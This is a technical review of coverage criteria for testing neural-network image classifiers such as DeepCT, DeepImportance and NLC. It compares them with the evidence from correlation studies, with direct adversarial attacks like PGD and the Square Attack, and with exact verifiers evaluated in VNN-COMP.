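A tester can measure which neurons affect the network's decisions instead of deciding in advance to test early or late layers. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) presents DeepImportance, a tool that makes this measurement.

DeepImportance ranks neurons by layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's predictions. The technique starts with the score of the predicted class and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons in the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. A neuron's contribution is its output multiplied by its connecting weight. For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 8 receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons, they get relevances of 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.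 DeepImportance adds up each neuron's relevance over the training images and keeps the m highest-ranking neurons in the tester's chosen layer.

Next, it divides each neuron's outputs on the training images into clusters of similar values. It uses an automatic score to choose the number of clusters, usually between two and four. Importance-driven coverage is the share of all possible cluster combinations across the m neurons that the tests have produced.

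DeepImportance is also a combinatorial criterion. It limits the number of combinations by covering full combinations of only a few neurons, whereas DeepCT covers small combinations of all the neurons in a layer. In the DeepImportance experiments, six neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and 12 neurons gave between 4,096 and 69,984. Including all 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5, with two clusters each, would give about 1.9 × 10^25.

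To check the ranking, Gerasimou and colleagues altered the pixels most relevant to each prediction and measured how much the selected neurons' outputs changed. In LeNet-5, the average change was 4.18 for the six highest-ranking neurons and 0.93 for six random ones. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the same technique identified both the pixels and the neurons. High-ranking neurons also tend to have large outputs, which can change by larger amounts.

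They then measured coverage separately for each layer, first with the original test images and then after adding copies with noise on the most relevant pixels. These are the results for LeNet-5 with six neurons per layer, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

| Layer | Original images | With noisy copies added | Relative increase | Share of missing combinations filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
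| First convolutional | 12.5% | 15.6% | 25% | 4% |
| Second convolutional | 31.0% | 36.6% | 18% | 8% |
| First fully connected | 37.0% | 44.2% | 19% | 11% |
| Second fully connected | 35.8% | 43.4% | 21% | 12% |

Gerasimou and colleagues emphasise that the increase in percentage points grows with depth, from 3.1 to 7.6, and conclude that the last hidden layer is suitable for assessing a test suite. However, the relative increase is largest in the first layer, as it is in the two smaller LeNet networks. The share of missing combinations filled is again higher in the deeper layers. The layers may also have different numbers of combinations, and 64 combinations are much easier to cover than 486.

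More importantly, these percentages show where the noisy copies produced new combinations, but not whether targets in the last hidden layer would lead to more adversarial examples than targets in the first. The DeepCT figures are more direct evidence on that question, despite the problem with the order of testing.

The ranking could still reduce the computation DeepCT needs. Keeping only the 12 most relevant neurons in the smaller network's last hidden layer would reduce that layer's pair configurations from 8,064 to 264. A tester could then check whether targeting the remaining configurations still produces adversarial examples about half of the time.

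### Combining measurements from all layers

Other criteria measure a layer as a whole. Surprise coverage, for example, compares the neuron outputs for each test with those for the training images, and measures how much of the range of differences the tests cover. It can be slow to compute. When Gerasimou and colleagues ran two versions on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, neither finished within their three-hour limit.

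*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) introduces NLC, which avoids choosing a layer by using all of them. For a layer with m neurons, it calculates the covariance of every pair of neurons, a measure of how strongly their outputs vary together over the test suite. The variance of each neuron counts as its covariance with itself. The layer's score is

NLC of the layer = (sum of the absolute values of all m² covariances) / m²

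and the network's score is the sum over its layers. A higher score indicates that the tests produced more varied outputs.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, the critical review from 2026, argues that most of the network can have little effect on this sum. Some layers have larger outputs than others, and covariances grow with the square of output size. If one of five otherwise similar layers has outputs ten times as large as the others, it contributes 100 times as much as each of them and accounts for 96% of the total. In the review's experiments, one layer dominated the score and the others contributed a negligible amount. A tester who tries to maximise NLC may therefore be testing mainly one layer without intending to.

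The size of a layer's outputs may be a poor guide to its influence on the result. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights and constants of one hidden layer by ten and dividing the weights that leave it by ten does not change any class score. But it would multiply that layer's NLC by 100. DeepCT's on/off states would stay the same, because the sign of each neuron's weighted sum does not change.

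DeepCT has its own imbalance because wide layers contain many more pairs than narrow ones. In the larger network, the first and last hidden layers together account for 65% of all pairs, and the two layers of 42 neurons for only 16%. A test suite could miss every pair in both narrow layers and still reach 84% sparse coverage. Reporting coverage separately for each layer would reveal such gaps and show which layers the tests had reached before DeepCT began to target them.

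## Does higher neuron coverage mean more adversarial examples found?

In DeepCT's results, coverage and the adversarial ratio rise together. But in studies that compared test suites of equal size, suites with higher neuron coverage usually did not have a larger share of failures, and sometimes had a smaller one. None of these studies measured DeepCT's criteria, so they make a link between 2-way coverage and detection less likely but don't rule it out.

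### Why both figures rise in DeepCT

On the smaller DeepCT network, dense coverage rose from about 82% after the first layer to 98% after the third, while the adversarial ratio rose from 0.3% to 9.9%. Random testing fits the same pattern, since it reached much lower coverage and found no adversarial examples.

Other things changed along with coverage. The suite roughly doubled in size, and larger suites tend to have higher coverage and find more adversarial examples, even if the two are unrelated. The target layer changed too, which could explain why the ratio rose as well as the total. The random tests also came from a different generator.

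Coverage and the number of adversarial examples may rise together mainly because both increase with the size of the perturbation. In a linear approximation, doubling every pixel change doubles the shift in each first-layer neuron's weighted sum and in the correct class's score lead over the other classes. More neurons then cross zero, and more images change class.

DeepCT's results by layer also count against a simple causal link between coverage and adversarial examples. DeepCT covered about 1,200 new activation configurations for each adversarial example it found in the first layer, but fewer than two for each one in the third.

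Enlarging a test suite can raise coverage even when the added tests are not adversarial, so a rise after adding adversarial examples can be misleading. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, measured k-multisection coverage on ResNet-20, a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. This criterion divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into 1,000 sections and measures the share that the tests reach. With 5,000 ordinary photographs, coverage was 58.53%. Adding 5,000 images from an adversarial attack raised it to 63.83%, the kind of increase that earlier studies had taken as support for their criteria. Adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50%.

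### Adversarial examples in every region

A coverage criterion divides the possible inputs into regions, and a test covers a region if its input falls in that region. One test can represent the whole region only if the network behaves similarly on all the inputs in it.

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue that this assumption fails for neural networks. Adversarial examples lie throughout the regions that structural coverage criteria define, while the available natural images are sparse. They therefore attribute earlier successes to searches designed to find adversarial examples rather than to high coverage.

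In DeepCT, images of several digits may produce the same configuration of a neuron pair, such as "first neuron on, second neuron off", with some classified correctly and some not. One correctly classified image is enough to cover the configuration, but it reveals little about the other images that produce it. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises the objection that neuron coverage criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural inputs that a network misclassifies.

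The second half of that objection applies to criteria with many small regions. The smaller DeepCT network has 160 hidden neurons, so k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron would have 160,000 in total. The network misclassifies 237 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and each image reaches at most 160 sections. Together, the misclassified images reach at most 24% of the sections, so a tester could cover most sections without finding a natural error.

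Li and colleagues' experiments were preliminary and, according to Chen and colleagues, used only two datasets. Li and colleagues' argument also has a gap, because adversarial examples can occur in every region and still be much more common in some. In DeepCT, 0.3% of first-layer tests and 51% of third-layer tests were adversarial. A criterion that picked out the regions with the most adversarial examples would be useful even if no region were free of them.

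*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) argues explicitly against Li and colleagues. Its evidence is about covering combinations of values in the data, which it treats as equivalent to covering a network's input layer. This evidence does not show whether the objection holds for hidden neurons, which DeepCT covers.

### Comparing suites of equal size

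Chen and colleagues gave every suite 1,000 inputs to remove the effect of suite size. For each network and attack, they built 500 suites, mixing ordinary and attack inputs in random proportions. They calculated the Spearman correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of attack inputs. The coefficient is 1 if suites with higher coverage always have a larger share, −1 if they always have a smaller one, and close to 0 if there is no consistent upward or downward trend.

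They tested nine combinations of network and dataset, covering images, driving and speech, in experiments that took more than six months. These are some of the results for the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which looks for a very small change that alters the class:

| Criterion | What it counts | LeNet-5, MNIST | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons with an output above 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
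| Top-k coverage | Neurons that have been among the three strongest in their layer | 0.18 | −0.17 | −0.71 |
| k-multisection coverage | Sections of each neuron's output range | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons that have exceeded their training maximum | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | Degrees of difference from the training data | 0.91 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
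| Sign-sign coverage | Neurons that switch a neuron in the next layer by themselves | not measured | −0.54 | not measured |

Each main criterion has 29 results across all networks and attacks. For k-multisection coverage, only one of the 29 showed a positive correlation of at least moderate strength (above 0.4), and 13 were negative. Strong activation coverage did best among the criteria that count parts of the network, with five of its 29 correlations above 0.4. The findings were the same when Chen and colleagues counted only inputs that the network got wrong.

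Surprise coverage did better, reaching at least moderate correlations on five of the nine combinations. But the measure depends on a cutoff meant to exclude irrelevant inputs. When Chen and colleagues lowered the cutoff to leave out the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation for one attack on ResNet-20 fell from 0.71 to −0.86.

The results also show the effect of perturbation size. On ResNet-20, strong activation coverage had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of attack images when those images came from the fast gradient sign method, which is not designed to keep its changes small. The correlations were 0.14, 0.14 and 0.06 for three attacks that make smaller changes. Chen and colleagues explain that the fast gradient sign method produces images farther from the originals, some of them no longer relevant to the task, and that these images push neurons beyond their usual range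 more easily. A study that used only this attack could have mistaken the effect of large perturbations for evidence that the coverage criterion is useful.

They also built suites from ordinary inputs only. No criterion reached even a moderate correlation with errors, but this test had little chance of finding one. LeNet-5 misclassified 1.32% of the MNIST test images, so a random suite of 1,000 contains about 13 errors, give or take four. The number of errors, which coverage is supposed to predict, therefore barely differs between suites.

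The problem also occurs in ordinary software. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and test effectiveness after controlling for suite size.

### Sign-sign coverage

Sign-sign coverage is one of the criteria most similar to DeepCT's for which anyone has measured such a correlation. It requires a test to switch one neuron on or off by itself and thereby switch a neuron in the next layer. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests of conventional software to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Like DeepCT's criterion, sign-sign coverage concerns the on/off states of pairs of neurons, but its pairs span two layers, and it counts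 changes between two inputs instead of the states that one input produces.

Chen and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their main study because it takes too long to calculate. They tried it on one network, VGG-16, with 200 suites of 1,000 inputs from CIFAR-10 and the C&W attack. Sign-sign coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of attack images in a suite, so suites with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of them. Allowing for random variation across 200 suites, the true coefficient is probably between about −0.63 and −0.43. The correlations for all other criteria were between −0.18 and 0.12 on the same network and attack.

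This result doesn't contradict the earlier one, in which a solver aiming at sign-sign targets produced an adversarial ratio of 9.8% on small MNIST networks. The earlier experiment used the criterion to set targets for a solver that altered images, while this one used it to grade existing test suites. A criterion can set targets that lead a solver to adversarial examples and still poorly predict how many a finished suite contains. DeepCT's adversarial ratio is likewise evidence of how well its targets and solver produce adversarial examples, not of how well coverage predicts the number in a suite.

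The −0.54 comes from a single network, dataset and attack, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why it is negative. It shows that this kind of coverage does not always rise with the share of adversarial inputs, but it does not show that coverage usually falls.

### Importance-driven coverage and the revised study

Yan, Chen and colleagues added importance-driven coverage, which is based on combinations of a few highly relevant neurons, in the 2023 revision of their 2020 study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*. They built suites of 800 inputs that included every class and contained up to 70% errors. On six image classifiers with four attacks each, the correlation between importance-driven coverage and the share of errors ranged from −0.78 to 0.45, and 15 of the 24 values were negative. On the study's one text classifier, which sorts newsgroup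 posts by topic, the correlation was 0.84.

The two versions disagree on some points. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the correlation between k-multisection coverage and the share of errors was 0.13 to 0.58 in the first version and −0.85 to −0.97 in the revision. The researchers used their own code for this criterion in the first version. In the revision, they used code from the criterion's inventors and required every suite to include all the classes. Either change, or a difference between the trained networks, might explain the reversal. Yan, Chen and colleagues attribute the negative values to errors concentrating near the ends of the neurons' output ranges, which means suites with more errors reach fewer sections overall.

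Because the correlation can change from positive to strongly negative with such details, it is a poor basis for predicting how well a criterion will work on a new network. In every version, though, no criterion that counts parts of a network reliably tracks failures in test suites of mixed classes.

### Generating tests with and without a coverage term

To find out whether deliberately increasing neuron coverage finds more adversarial examples, a tester needs to run the same generator with and without the coverage goal. A correlation across existing test suites doesn't show this.

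*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage and made an early comparison of this kind. Its tool alters an image until several similar networks give different predictions for it, and a weight in the tool's objective can switch the coverage goal on or off. The paper judged the benefit of the coverage goal by diversity, measured as the average total pixel change between the generated images and their seed. This measures perturbation size, so a coverage goal that simply caused larger changes would also look beneficial.

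Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger comparison. They added a coverage term to two standard attacks, C&W and projected gradient descent (PGD). With this addition, C&W looks for the pixel changes δ that minimise

α × (attack loss) + (size of δ) + λ × (unevenness of the neurons' outputs)

The attack loss falls as the network comes closer to misclassifying the image. The last term falls as the outputs within a layer become more even, which tends to switch on inactive neurons. λ sets the weight of this term, and λ = 0 gives the original attack.

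Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 suites of 100 images for eight networks, including digit classifiers, photograph classifiers and two networks that steer a car. The average success rate of the attacks was 65% without a neuron coverage term, 53% with the term at a weight of 1, 43% at 1,000 and 35% at 100,000. They also calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and success rate for 64 combinations of network, attack and activation threshold. Only two correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative.

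The success rate may fall because higher coverage makes misclassification harder, or because any second goal makes the attack less effective at its first. Adding an unrelated term of similar weight, such as one that favours brighter images, would distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the result counts against adding coverage to an attack that already works. About 23% of the suites had a success rate of 100%, so the extra goal does not always lower the success rate.

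Another experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues shows how a generator can raise coverage without testing a network more thoroughly. They started with 30 correctly classified images of each MNIST digit and altered them to increase neuron coverage, which rose by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making images look more like an 8 to the network is an easy way to increase coverage.

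Harel-Canada and colleagues present their result as a lack of correlation and warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they do not call coverage useless.

### Coverage and the robustness of whole networks

Some studies test whether coverage predicts how robust a network is, rather than whether a test suite will find adversarial examples. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, then retrained each one three times, once on the results of each of three attacks, for a total of 100 networks. They measured coverage with the original test images and compared it with the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input must change before any adversarial example can exist. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

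Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER robustness score, between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. All networks for a given dataset were tested on the same images, which means the differences in coverage came from the networks and not from the choice of tests. The result is therefore little help in deciding whether to prefer a test suite with higher coverage.

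Dong and colleagues' retraining result is more relevant in practice. They compared how much the attack images raised coverage with how much retraining on those images improved robustness, and found no positive correlation for any criterion. They suggest that retraining may change a network so much that it is effectively a new one, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug normally leaves the rest of the program alone. They also warn that the correlations varied between families of networks.

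Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) also studied retraining in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. They generated the training images with a coverage-guided tool. According to Yang and colleagues, model quality did not improve in step with coverage.

One response is to choose tests by a measure more directly connected to robustness. RobOT (Wang et al., 2021) scores each test by how the network's loss changes around it, and uses the scores to generate and select tests for retraining. This avoids the assumption that activating more neurons helps. It also doesn't use the idea behind DeepCT, since the score doesn't depend on which neuron combinations have occurred.

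### Coverage as a measure of diversity

Another defence of coverage is that it measures how varied a test suite is, and that variety matters even if it does not raise the share of failures. A suite of 1,000 adversarial examples that all turn a 3 into an 8 has a perfect adversarial ratio but tests very little.

Yan, Chen and colleagues tested this defence by building suites from between 10% and 100% of the classes. They kept the suite size at 800 and the share of errors at 50%. The table compares the results with their correlations for errors, as ranges over the six image classifiers and four attacks:

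| Criterion | Correlation with share of errors | Correlation with share of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.64 to 0.40 | 0.65 to 1.00 |
| Top-k coverage | −0.50 to 0.44 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| k-multisection coverage | −0.98 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Importance-driven coverage | −0.78 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.99 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 0.18 to 0.98 | −0.83 to 0.25 |

The two simplest criteria consistently correlate with the number of classes in a suite but not the number of errors, while surprise coverage consistently correlates with errors but not classes. The correlations with classes look stronger than they would for individual suites, because Yan, Chen and colleagues calculated them from the median coverage at each of ten levels. They show that typical coverage rises with the number of classes, but not that coverage can rank two particular suites. A tester with labelled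 images can count the classes directly, so coverage is more useful for kinds of variety that labels do not capture.

*NCCR* (2025) reports that in three MNIST classifiers, images of the same digit activated similar neurons, while images of different digits activated different ones. Since each class has its own typical level of neuron coverage, the paper calls it unreasonable to increase coverage blindly.

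When all the inputs came from a single group of classes, Yan, Chen and colleagues did find a positive correlation between errors and several criteria, including neuron coverage and importance-driven coverage. DeepCT's tests are closer to this case, since each starts from one image. But the correlation may arise because misclassified inputs raise coverage, not because seeking higher coverage helps find errors. For example, if an altered 3 activates the neurons that normally respond to an 8, the network is likely to misclassify it, and coverage rises because those neurons were inactive before.

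The number of distinct weaknesses found would be a better measure of variety for tests around a single seed. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues that counting misclassified inputs is highly misleading because many fail for the same reason. It therefore groups them into clusters that approximate faults, and correlates coverage with the number of faults. DeepCT's roughly 800 adversarial examples per seed could form hundreds of clusters or only two or three. If test suites with higher 2-way coverage contained more clusters, coverage would be useful in a way that the adversarial ratio does not measure.

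### Doubts about the yardstick

Recent critics question whether criteria should be judged by adversarial examples at all. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, the 2026 critical review, examines the evidence for NLC, the criterion based on how the outputs of a layer's neurons vary together. NLC's developers expected a good criterion to give higher coverage to adversarial images from two attacks than to the ordinary test set. The review found that many older criteria also pass this check, so passing it is little reason to prefer NLC.

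The review adds that the expected order may be wrong. A suite that concentrates on difficult cases can reveal many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves most of the input space untested. A criterion tuned to adversarial examples may also miss failures on unusual but natural inputs. On this view, the weak correlations in the earlier studies arise partly because coverage was used to measure the wrong thing.

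*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) concludes that neuron coverage is unlikely to become a reliable way to evaluate a network. High coverage shows that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training. If the training data lacked something important, such as snow-covered road signs, the network may have no neurons that respond to it, and a test suite with the same gap could still reach high coverage. A better coverage criterion would not fix this. The problem matters less for local robustness, where the tester only wants to know what happens close to a given image.

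### Pairs of neurons within a layer

None of these correlation studies measured DeepCT's criterion, t-way coverage. Chen and colleagues list it as future work, and their revised study does not include it either. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured only the coverage of single neurons.

The difference could matter because neuron coverage counts only neurons that switch on, so a suite in which every neuron is always on scores 100%. Its dense 2-way coverage would be 25% and its sparse coverage 0%, because DeepCT also requires the neurons to be off, separately and together. Making every image look like an 8 is therefore much less effective at increasing 2-way coverage. The studies also used suites drawn from many images, where the mix of classes affects coverage, while DeepCT's tests for a seed all stay near one image.

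DeepCT's criterion has the weakness that Li and colleagues describe, because each pair configuration can include both adversarial and harmless inputs. Sign-sign and importance-driven coverage also measure several neurons together, and neither reliably tracked failures in image classifiers.

Someone with a stored set of DeepCT tests could check this without running the solver again. For each seed on the smaller network, they could draw 500 random subsets of 1,000 tests from the 8,032 and correlate dense coverage with the adversarial ratio. Each subset would need the same mix of layers, about 507 tests from the first, 336 from the second and 157 from the third, because third-layer tests are much more likely to be adversarial. The subsets would also need similar distances from the seed. Large subsets might all have nearly the same coverage, which would hide a correlation, so the analysis would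 be worth repeating with subsets of 100.

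## How do both compare with direct attacks and exact verification?

A tester who only wants to know whether a network is locally robust at a seed input should attack it directly, then run an exact verifier if the attack fails. An attack searches for an input that changes the predicted class, without setting targets for individual neurons. A verifier either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists within the perturbation budget.

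Ma and colleagues compared DeepCT with random noise but not with a direct attack. A direct attack would have been a more informative baseline because, like DeepCT, it can use the network's weights.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of this kind, repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

1. Start at the seed input or at a random point within the perturbation budget.
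2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the correct class's lead over its closest rival. The gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the lead.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the lead.
4. If a pixel has left the budget or the range from 0 to 1, reset it to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection".
5. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise go back to step 2, and after a set number of steps start again from a new random point.

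Computing a gradient takes roughly as long as running the network three times, so an attack of 100 steps takes about as long as 300 network runs. Ma and colleagues used 10,000 runs for random tests on each seed, which is equivalent to about 33 such attacks. At one millisecond per run, 10,000 runs take ten seconds.

DeepCT's 8,032 tests per seed on the smaller network would take one to two hours of solver time. A tester who needs only one adversarial example could stop much earlier. About one in 345 first-layer tests was adversarial, so finding the first example would typically take three to five minutes. Starting with third-layer tests would cut that to a second or two if they work as well when run first as they did in their original order.

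If the lead changes linearly with the pixels, PGD moves directly toward the worst case. When a seed's lead is 20% of the largest possible drop, changing every pixel by just over 0.03 in the right direction flips the class, so four PGD steps of 0.01 are enough. In the same simplified network, 10,000 random tests had less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of success.

Real networks are not linear, and PGD can miss an adversarial example. The two-input network that illustrated DeepCT's linear program shows how. Its neuron n2 is always off for valid inputs, so only the outputs v₁ and v₃ of neurons n1 and n3 matter. Sun and colleagues also give weights for the next layer, and treating its three neurons as class scores turns the network into a classifier:

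class 1: 2v₁ + v₃

class 2: 3v₁ − 5v₃

class 3: −v₁ + 9v₃

At the seed input a = 0.5, b = 0.3, neuron n3 is off and the scores are 4.6, 6.9 and −2.3. The network predicts class 2, whose score exceeds that of class 1 by v₁ − 6v₃ = 2.3.

Suppose the perturbation budget is 0.3. While n3 is off, class 2's lead equals 4a + b, so PGD lowers both inputs. After six steps of 0.05 it reaches a = 0.2, b = 0, where class 2 still leads by 0.8 and neither input can go lower. But at a = 0.2, b = 0.6, n3 is on and class 1 wins by 1. PGD finds this region only if it starts where n3 is on. From a = 0.4, b = 0.5, for example, it lowers a, raises b and changes the class in three steps. About 22% of random starting points have n3 on, so ten restarts find an adversarial example 92% of the time.

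Random testing would also do well here, since one in 36 inputs within the budget is adversarial. With only two input variables, random changes have little opportunity to cancel out.

### Random search with feedback

An attack can also work without gradients. The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, sees only the class scores. For the L-infinity distance, it works as follows:

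1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each brighter or darker than the original by the full budget.
2. Choose a square at a random position, and change all its pixels to the brightest or the darkest value that the budget allows.
3. Run the network. Keep the change if the correct class's lead has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stop when the predicted class changes.

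The standard schedule has 10,000 iterations, the same number of network runs that Ma and colleagues allowed for random testing on each seed. If the squares initially cover half of an MNIST image, they start 20 pixels wide, shrink to 14 after ten iterations and 7 after 200, and end as single pixels.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, against ordinary networks and networks trained to resist attacks. They report that it can achieve higher success rates than gradient attacks on standard benchmarks, even though it never uses the weights. On ImageNet, it needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer network runs than a leading earlier attack that also used only scores.

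The Square Attack's advantage over gradient attacks may come partly from results on defended networks. It is unaffected by gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares to suit convolutional networks, so squares may help less on the fully connected networks that DeepCT tested.

In a footnote, they distinguish random search from random sampling within the budget. Both draw changes at random, but random search builds on every change that helps. In the simplified linear network, such a search could start with a random change of +0.15 or −0.15 to each of the 784 pixels, then reverse one pixel's change at a time and keep the reversal if the lead falls. After one pass, every pixel's change lowers the lead, which has then dropped as far as it can. For the seed with a lead of 20%, trying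 about a fifth of the pixels, or roughly 160 network runs, is typically enough to eliminate the lead. The failure of DeepCT's random baseline is therefore evidence against ignoring feedback, but not against choosing tests at random.

A failed random search still doesn't prove that a network is robust. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a general form of random search approaches a point where no small change helps much, but only for smooth networks and under conditions that their square-shaped perturbations do not directly satisfy. The search may also get stuck at such a point without finding an adversarial example, as at a = 0.2, b = 0 in the two-input network.

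### How an exact verifier works

A verifier receives a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property and a time limit. It returns a counterexample, reports that none exists, or runs out of time. For local robustness, the allowed inputs are those within the perturbation budget, and a counterexample is any of these that the network assigns to another class.

Most of the strongest verifiers use branch-and-bound:

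1. Run an attack such as PGD, and stop if it succeeds.
2. Calculate a lower bound on the correct class's lead that holds for every input within the budget.
3. If the bound is positive for every rival class, the network is locally robust at the seed.
4. Otherwise, choose a neuron that could be either on or off and treat the two cases separately. Knowing the neuron's state makes the bound in each case tighter.
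5. Continue splitting until every case has a positive bound, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

In the two-input classifier, n3 is the only neuron that can switch within the budgets below. The table gives lower bounds on the lead of class 2 over class 1:

| Perturbation budget | Bound without splitting | Bound with n3 off | Bound with n3 on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.95 | not needed | not needed | robust |
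| 0.22 | −0.24 | 1.2 | 0.2 | robust |
| 0.30 | −1.6 | 0.8 | −1.0 | counterexample at a = 0.2, b = 0.6 |

At a budget of 0.22, the bound without splitting combines the lowest possible output of n1 with the highest possible output of n3. These cannot occur together, because n1 is lowest when b is small and n3 is highest when b is large. Splitting on n3 removes the contradiction, and both cases are safe. At the first two budgets, the bound on the lead over class 3 is positive without splitting.

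A failed call to DeepCT's solver rules out only one pattern of neuron states. A verifier's bound covers every pattern that its undecided neurons could form, so a single bound can rule out an enormous number of patterns.

The number of cases a verifier must check can still double with every split. If the switching neurons are spread evenly and the tests stayed within the budget, DeepCT's final sparse coverage of 93.62% on the smaller network implies that about 155 of its 160 neurons can switch near a typical seed. A verifier can handle such a network only if its bounds settle most cases after a few splits.

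### What verifiers can settle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on shared problems and equally priced hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools from 11 teams, up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

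The CORA benchmark has the networks most similar to DeepCT's. Its networks have seven hidden layers of 250 neurons each, and the MNIST versions have about 575,000 parameters, ten times as many as the smaller DeepCT network. The time limits average 30 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, each settled 152 of the 180 problems, finding 127 counterexamples and 25 proofs.

These figures show only roughly what verifiers can do on MNIST, because they combine MNIST with two datasets of colour images and the benchmark's description does not state the perturbation budgets. If each dataset supplied 60 problems, the best tools settled at least 32 of the MNIST ones, since only 28 problems across all three datasets were unsettled.

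DeepCT's networks are smaller, but its budget of 0.15 is large, about 38/255 on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A benchmark of convolutional networks for colour images uses budgets of only 1/255 to 8/255, yet α,β-CROWN still failed to settle up to 14% of the problems for one of those networks within 1,000 seconds each. For DeepCT's networks at 0.15, however, a verifier's initial attack would probably settle most cases without a proof, because DeepCT found an adversarial example for every seed it tried. Proofs would be needed more often at smaller budgets.

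One competition entry, SuperSimple, shows how far an attack goes by itself. It runs PGD, then calculates bounds without splitting any neurons:

| Benchmark | Problems | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 180 | 127 | 126 | 25 | 21 |
| Relusplitter | 120 | 24 | 24 | 96 | 28 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 45 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
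| All in the main track | 3,373 | 1,182 | 1,007 | 1,982 | 544 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. It took between 0.20 and 0.34 seconds on each of the last seven CORA problems with a known counterexample. Relusplitter rewrites networks, including some MNIST classifiers, into equivalent ones with more undecided neurons. This makes proofs harder, but PGD still found every known counterexample.

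SoundnessBench is the exception. Its designers, the α,β-CROWN team, built in counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Such cases may be rare in ordinary networks, but they show that a failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists.

The competition also included SobolBox, which samples evenly across the allowed inputs, then refines the most promising samples using only the network's inputs and outputs. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark with five inputs, it found 42 of the 47 known counterexamples, compared with 38 for SuperSimple. On a sentence-classification benchmark with 30 inputs, it found only 203 of 662, while SuperSimple found all of them. The benchmarks differ in other ways, including their time limits, but the results are consistent with sampling becoming less effective as the number of inputs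 grows.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, as the competition's organisers do. A report that no counterexample exists depends on the verifier being correct, and rounding errors can matter when an input lies very close to the decision boundary. The organisers award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. They penalised α,β-CROWN once and another tool, NeuralSAT, 94 times, although these counts include penalties for missing counterexamples. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to supply proofs that other software can check.

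### Separating coverage from the search method

To find out whether neuron combinations are useful targets, a tester could keep the search method, perturbation budget and computing time the same and change only the objective:

| Objective | Choice of target | What the search tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A pair configuration that has not yet occurred | Put the two neurons into the required states |
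| Random targets | Any pair configuration, whether or not it has occurred | Put the two neurons into the required states |
| Classification margin | None | Lower the correct class's lead |

Gradient search suits all three objectives, since Sekhon and Sun and colleagues have already used it to steer neurons towards target states.

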